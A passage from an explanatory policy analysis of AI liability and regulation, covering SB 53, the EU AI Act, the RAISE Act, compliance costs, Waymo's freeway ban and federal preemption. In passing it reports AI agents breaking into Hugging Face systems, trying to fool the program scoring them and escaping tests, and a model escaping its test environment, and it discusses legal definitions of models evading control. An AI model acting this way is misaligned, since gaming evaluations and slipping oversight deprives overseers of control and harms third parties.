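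Weil replies to the first group that legislatures could set clear liability rules before any accident, and that governments can subsidise useful AI directly instead of letting its makers impose risks on others. To deal with overconfidence, he would require developers to buy more insurance as their models became more dangerous. A developer could not release a model unless it found an insurer or raised enough capital to cover the risk itself.

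This is close to licensing, with an insurer in place of a government agency, and Weil calls it a hybrid. It is also limited by what insurers can cover. If the law required cover for the worst catastrophe and no insurer could provide it, the requirement would in effect ban any model capable of causing one. If the law capped the amount, the public would bear the rest of the risk, as it does under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits what American nuclear operators must pay after an accident. Weil rejects this for AI because he wants developers to bear the risk of catastrophe.

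Weil also accepts that lawsuits can't address some harms. Voters can't easily claim compensation for political disinformation, and American courts may not have power over foreign developers. An open model might also give a rival laboratory ideas that push a third company to rush to release something dangerous. No court would hold the open model's maker responsible for that, so he thinks some direct regulation of open models may be warranted. He would also consider security rules, along with government help, for companies that can't protect their models from foreign states.

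## What the rules require, cost and achieve

Legislators in Europe and the United States have written several advance rules for AI. None depends on a risk of extinction, and one applies to a single fake sexual image.

### Laws that start well below extinction

In this table, "both" means misuse and systems that pursue goals too literally.

| Law | Start date | Smallest harm it addresses | Type of harm |
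|---|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | Criminal penalties May 2025, removal duty May 2026 | One intimate image published without consent | Misuse |
| EU AI Act | Bans February 2025, duties for general-purpose models August 2025 | Serious harm to one person | Both |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Both |
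| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Same as California | Both |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, audits January 2028 | Same as California | Both |

The Take It Down Act makes it a federal crime to publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether the image is real or AI-generated. Since May 2026, websites and apps that host users' posts have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. A bill that would let victims sue the people who make and share fakes passed the Senate in January 2026, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). Another bill, against deceptive AI-generated media about federal candidates, had been introduced but had not advanced by June.

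The EU AI Act bans some uses of AI, including social scoring and manipulating people into decisions likely to cause them significant harm. The ban on manipulation covers systems that have this effect as well as those designed to have it, so it could apply to a product whose makers meant no harm. In December 2026 the EU added nudifying tools to the list. But it has postponed most of the Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring software, until December 2027.

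The Act also has stricter duties for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations does. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A voluntary code explains how to comply. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares the main laws and proposals, lists the code's reporting deadlines. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for even one death, and 15 for serious harm to someone's health, rights or property.

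California's SB 53 has a much higher threshold. Its strictest duties apply to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. They have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority.

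The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk by the size of the harm and by what the model does. The model must materially contribute to the harm in one of three ways:

- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight.
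- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The legislature wrote that it was concerned about "both malicious uses and malfunctions". Its thresholds for deaths and damage are roughly consistent, because the Department of Transportation values a life at $14.2 million, which puts 50 deaths at $710 million. The 1956 Grand Canyon collision would have met the threshold for deaths. The AI-related losses that Americans reported to the FBI in 2025 totaled $893 million, which would have fallen short of the threshold for damage even if a single scam had caused them all.

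SB 53 also contains a version of the marginal risk test. It excludes information that a model provides if people could find much the same information elsewhere, but other general-purpose AI models don't count as "elsewhere". A company therefore can't excuse a dangerous answer by pointing out that a rival's chatbot would have given it. This rule is stricter than Moonshot's promise not to go beyond what other open models can do.

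New York's RAISE Act copies most of this but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. The act also creates an office that can add reporting requirements by regulation, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It leaves out California's whistleblower protections. Illinois went further than either state by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

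### How well the duties fit the harms

The next table matches each harm from earlier sections with the most relevant duty, then covers three kinds of model that are hard to regulate.

| Harm or model | Main duty | How it would help | Gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake fraud | Label deepfakes (EU) | Targets can tell that a video or voice is fake | Criminals won't label them |
| Fake sexual images | Remove within 48 hours of a request (US) | Fewer people see the image | The victim has to find it first |
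| Election deepfakes | Label deepfakes (EU) | Voters know what they are seeing | No equivalent federal law in the US |
| Cyberattacks | Assess catastrophic risk (EU, states) | Developers can add safeguards before release | State laws may miss attacks that a person directs |
| Biological weapons | Assess catastrophic risk (EU, states) | Developers can withhold or restrict a dangerous model | Under state law, companies choose their own danger thresholds |
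| Agents that break into computers | Report serious incidents (EU, states) | Regulators learn from failures | State laws miss most break-ins that injure nobody |
| Harmful feeds and flattery | Ban on harmful manipulation (EU) | Companies must change the product | Significant harm is hard to prove |
| Open-weight models | Assess risk before release | Developers can still decide not to publish | Nobody can recall downloaded copies |
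| Foreign models | Follow local rules to serve local users | Companies want to keep their customers | Fines are hard to collect abroad |
| Models used only inside a company | Send risk summaries to the state | Officials hear about a danger before release | Companies write the summaries, which stay secret |

SB 53 leaves a large gap for cyberattacks. It counts a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight or escapes someone's control. In several of the worst breaches Anthropic described in September 2026, a person directed every step. An attack directed this way would probably fall outside the definition even if it did as much damage as NotPetya, about $10 billion. The law therefore covers fully autonomous attacks better than attacks directed by people, although there is more evidence of harm from attacks people direct.

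The incident reports have a similar weakness. An event counts as a critical safety incident if it involves

- stolen or altered model weights that lead to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, and there is no sign that it did $1 billion of damage. OpenAI's agents tried to fool the program that scored them, so the fourth test might apply. But a lawyer could argue that a scorer is not a safety control. SB 53 may therefore not have required OpenAI to report that break-in, or the two earlier ones that the company didn't disclose.

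These laws do not cover most near misses, the incidents that aviation authorities found so useful. A simple remedy would be to require a report whenever a company's AI agent enters someone else's computer without permission. New York's new office could probably add this requirement by regulation, without another law.

SB 53 also lets each company set its own safety standard. The state can fine a company that breaks its own framework, but the law sets no limit on acceptable risk, so a cautious lawyer might advise the company to promise less. The company must publish its framework and explain any major change, so customers and journalists could notice if it weakened its promises. The auditors in Illinois will check whether companies comply, which is useful but won't strengthen a weak framework.

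### Open, foreign and unreleased models

SB 53 treats publishing a model's weights as a release, so a large developer must summarise its risk assessments first. After that, the law can do little about someone who downloads the model and removes its safeguards. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, though this would not have worked on copies that other people already held on their own machines. CSIS describes this "kill switch" as one of the bill's most controversial provisions, and none of the newer state bills it examined in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan includes one.

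The size thresholds also leave out some capable models. California does not require a foreign start-up with revenue below $500 million to publish a framework, however good its model is at hacking. The state's legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models might become dangerous and said that it might then need another law. The EU is more flexible because it can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. That should include a Chinese model that a New York company runs, but the state would struggle to collect a penalty from a developer with no assets in the United States.

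It is hard to tell which companies the thresholds cover, because developers often keep their training figures secret and outsiders have to guess. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* puts the number at about five to eight, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. CSIS relied on estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 listed only three models above 10²⁶ calculations, from two companies, OpenAI and xAI. A regulator with the power to inspect developers' training figures could settle the question quickly.

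Unreleased models matter because an internal OpenAI model did most of the damage at Hugging Face. California's rules cover these models as well as products on sale. A large developer must assess the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight, and must send the state a summary about every three months. The public cannot obtain these summaries through records requests. Secrecy may encourage companies to be frank, and it keeps dangerous details from attackers, but it also means Hugging Face could not have learned from a summary that OpenAI's agents were escaping their tests.

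### What compliance costs

SB 53 probably costs the companies it covers little. The legislature noted that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, and a company can meet the law's transparency duties in the system card it publishes with a new model. This overlap also limits the law's benefit, because if a company was already doing everything the law requires, the law makes the company's promises enforceable but adds no new precautions.

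New York also charges large developers for the running costs of its office. If the office cost $10 million a year (an invented figure) and eight companies split the bill equally, each would pay $1.25 million. That would be 0.25% of revenue for a company just above the threshold, and a smaller percentage for larger companies.

The EU's rules for high-risk uses apply to many more businesses, so their cost matters more. In its 2021 impact assessment, the European Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, or about 4% of its value. Checking compliance would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. These are forecasts by the body that proposed the law, and they don't include everything a new company might have to build. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe*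 (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) puts the cost of setting up a quality management system from scratch at €193,000 to €330,000. That would be 10% to 17% of a year's revenue for a company that earns €2 million, but less than 0.1% for one that earns €500 million.

Research on earlier regulation supports the worry about small firms. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019. They found that Europe's privacy law led about a third of existing apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Some of the apps that left may have been little used or careless with people's data, but nobody can know which of the apps that were never released would have become valuable.

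That study is fairly good evidence that broad rules can discourage small developers, but weak evidence against SB 53, because the privacy law applied to almost anyone who handled Europeans' data, including a student with a free game. Size thresholds avoid most of this burden but can discourage innovation by firms just below them. French firms take on extra duties when they reach 50 employees, and *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) found that firms just below that size innovated less when their markets grew. It estimated that the duties reduced innovation across the economy by around 5%. California's threshold should affect far fewer decisions than the French one, because few AI companies are anywhere near $500 million in revenue.

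The penalties may be too small to influence the companies that matter most. SB 53 allows a fine of up to $1 million per violation, which a company with $10 billion in annual revenue earns in less than an hour. New York allows up to $3 million for repeat violations. By contrast, the EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of worldwide revenue, or €300 million for a company that earns €10 billion. A state fine could also damage a company's reputation, but a company that expected a large gain from releasing a model early might well accept both.

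### What the laws have achieved so far

There is very little evidence yet on whether these laws reduce harm. California must publish summaries of critical safety incidents from January 2027, and New York from January 2028. The summaries will be anonymous and combine many cases, and the individual reports are secret. So the public can't yet see how many incidents have been reported to California, let alone whether a report prevented another incident. A low count could mean that companies had few failures or that the definition of an incident excluded most of them.

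Publishing safety frameworks has already allowed some outside scrutiny. In February 2026, Fortune reported that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI denied it, and the accusation doesn't establish a violation. Before SB 53, breaking a promise of this kind would not have been grounds for a state fine.

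A better test would compare companies' behaviour before and after the laws. CSIS cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, which found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks. The institute campaigns on existential risk and may grade harshly, but it could assess the same companies again with the same criteria. If all seven now do such tests and some have delayed releases because of the results, that would be evidence that transparency rules change what companies do. Longer documents without such changes would mean that the rules had mostly added paperwork.

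The most useful measures of the Take It Down Act's effect would be how many valid requests platforms receive, how many images they remove within 48 hours, and how often the images reappear, but the Act doesn't make platforms publish any of this. The Act is also poorly suited to an episode like Grok's, because a woman who finds one picture of herself can have it removed but may never learn of the others. Rules about how companies design image generators, such as the EU's ban on nudifying tools, suit such a case better, though the ban is too new for anyone to have measured its effect.

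The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August 2026, so even a strict regulator might not have finished a case by December.

### When a restriction can cost lives

Regulators can also do harm by keeping a safer technology off the road. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered an area closed for construction. One tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, and its cars kept running on city streets.

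Waymo's own analysis covers more than 270 million driverless miles and finds that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). If that advantage held on freeways, sending passengers back to human drivers would injure people. The number of extra injury crashes would be

miles that people drive instead × (human crash rate − Waymo's crash rate).

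Suppose, with invented figures, that people drive 10 million freeway miles that Waymo would have driven, and that human drivers have one injury crash per million miles. If Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes, it would have had about 1.8 instead of 10, so the restriction would cause roughly eight. If Waymo were no safer than people on freeways, the restriction would cause none.

A regulator can't use the 82% figure to decide which case is closer to the truth, because it comes from the company and is an average over everything the cars did. Freeways have higher speeds, and a car that enters a closed lane could kill several road workers at once. A regulator can learn little about that danger from an average built from ordinary trips. Waymo itself paused freeway rides across the country, and by the end of November it had issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops'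 *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

California's decision was therefore reasonable as a temporary measure. It applied to the roads where the cars had failed and let the city service continue. A ban on all driverless cars would have been much harder to defend, since most of the evidence suggests that they prevent injuries on city streets. Once Waymo can show that its cars reliably recognise closures and obey police, each further month of the freeway restriction could lead to more injuries than it prevents. Regulators could guard against this by stating in advance what evidence would end the restriction.

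### Whether Washington should override the states

Congress can override, or preempt, state laws. As of early December 2026 it had not passed a general law on frontier models, so the state laws remain the main binding American rules for their developers. In an order of December 2025, President Trump set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states with "onerous" ones. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, argues that no president or agency can erase state laws and has contested every federal attempt to do so since that order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

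In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state laws that impose "undue burdens". It argued that AI development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Under the plan, states could still enforce general laws that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud. A state could prosecute someone who used voice cloning to commit fraud, but it couldn't tell a developer how to build a model.

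Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made the most serious attempt at a compromise. Their June draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group said the draft did too little about "dangers of advanced AI". LawAI, a legal research group, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI so far but thought Congress should not pass it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

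In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act. It would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits and report critical incidents to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department, according to Capitol Releases, a site that collects congressional press releases. The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the bill also includes an emergency power and limits its preemption of state law to three functions, which the sponsors describe as transparency, auditing and catastrophic risk reporting. The bill would replace much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act but should leave most state laws on chatbots and deepfakes in place.

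Supporters want one national standard so that companies don't have to follow 50 different ones. Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, said the bill would let smaller innovators build technology "instead of navigating unnecessary federal red tape", according to *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, from Lori Trahan's office. Another co-sponsor, Erin Houchin, cited that week's news that a model had escaped its developer's test environment. She thought such news should not "stay behind closed doors".

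The complaint about conflicting rules is weaker for frontier models than for AI in general. California, New York and Illinois have adopted laws so similar that they amount to a national standard in practice, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A company that reports every incident within New York's 72 hours will nearly always meet California's 15-day deadline. California and New York let their regulators accept an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of their own, so Congress could remove some of the duplication without overriding either state. The complaint is more convincing for chatbots, on which legislators in 34 states have proposed bills.

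Opponents of preemption worry that Congress will replace state protections with weaker ones, or with nothing. CSIS adds that states have been useful test beds. The heaviest proposals, such as SB 1047, failed, while lighter ones became law, and Congress can now borrow from them. But a model released in California is available everywhere, so the strictest large state can set policy for people who had no vote there. California's legislators seem to see the appeal of a single standard, since SB 53 overrides any city or county rule on the same subject adopted since the start of 2025.

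A federal law with narrow preemption looks better than either extreme, if it is at least as strict as the state rules it replaces. The federal government can see classified intelligence about weapons and foreign hackers and deal with other countries, which California can't. Blocking state rules before such a law exists would remove the main binding rules on American frontier developers without replacing them.

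Congress has moved slowly on AI. By mid-September its members had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*) and were more willing to regulate (McDaniel 2026, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*). But they had not agreed on what to do, and Trump still opposed regulation (Roll Call 2026, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*). Any bill that doesn't pass by early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*) think Democratic control could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, but they don't expect it to end the patchwork of state laws.
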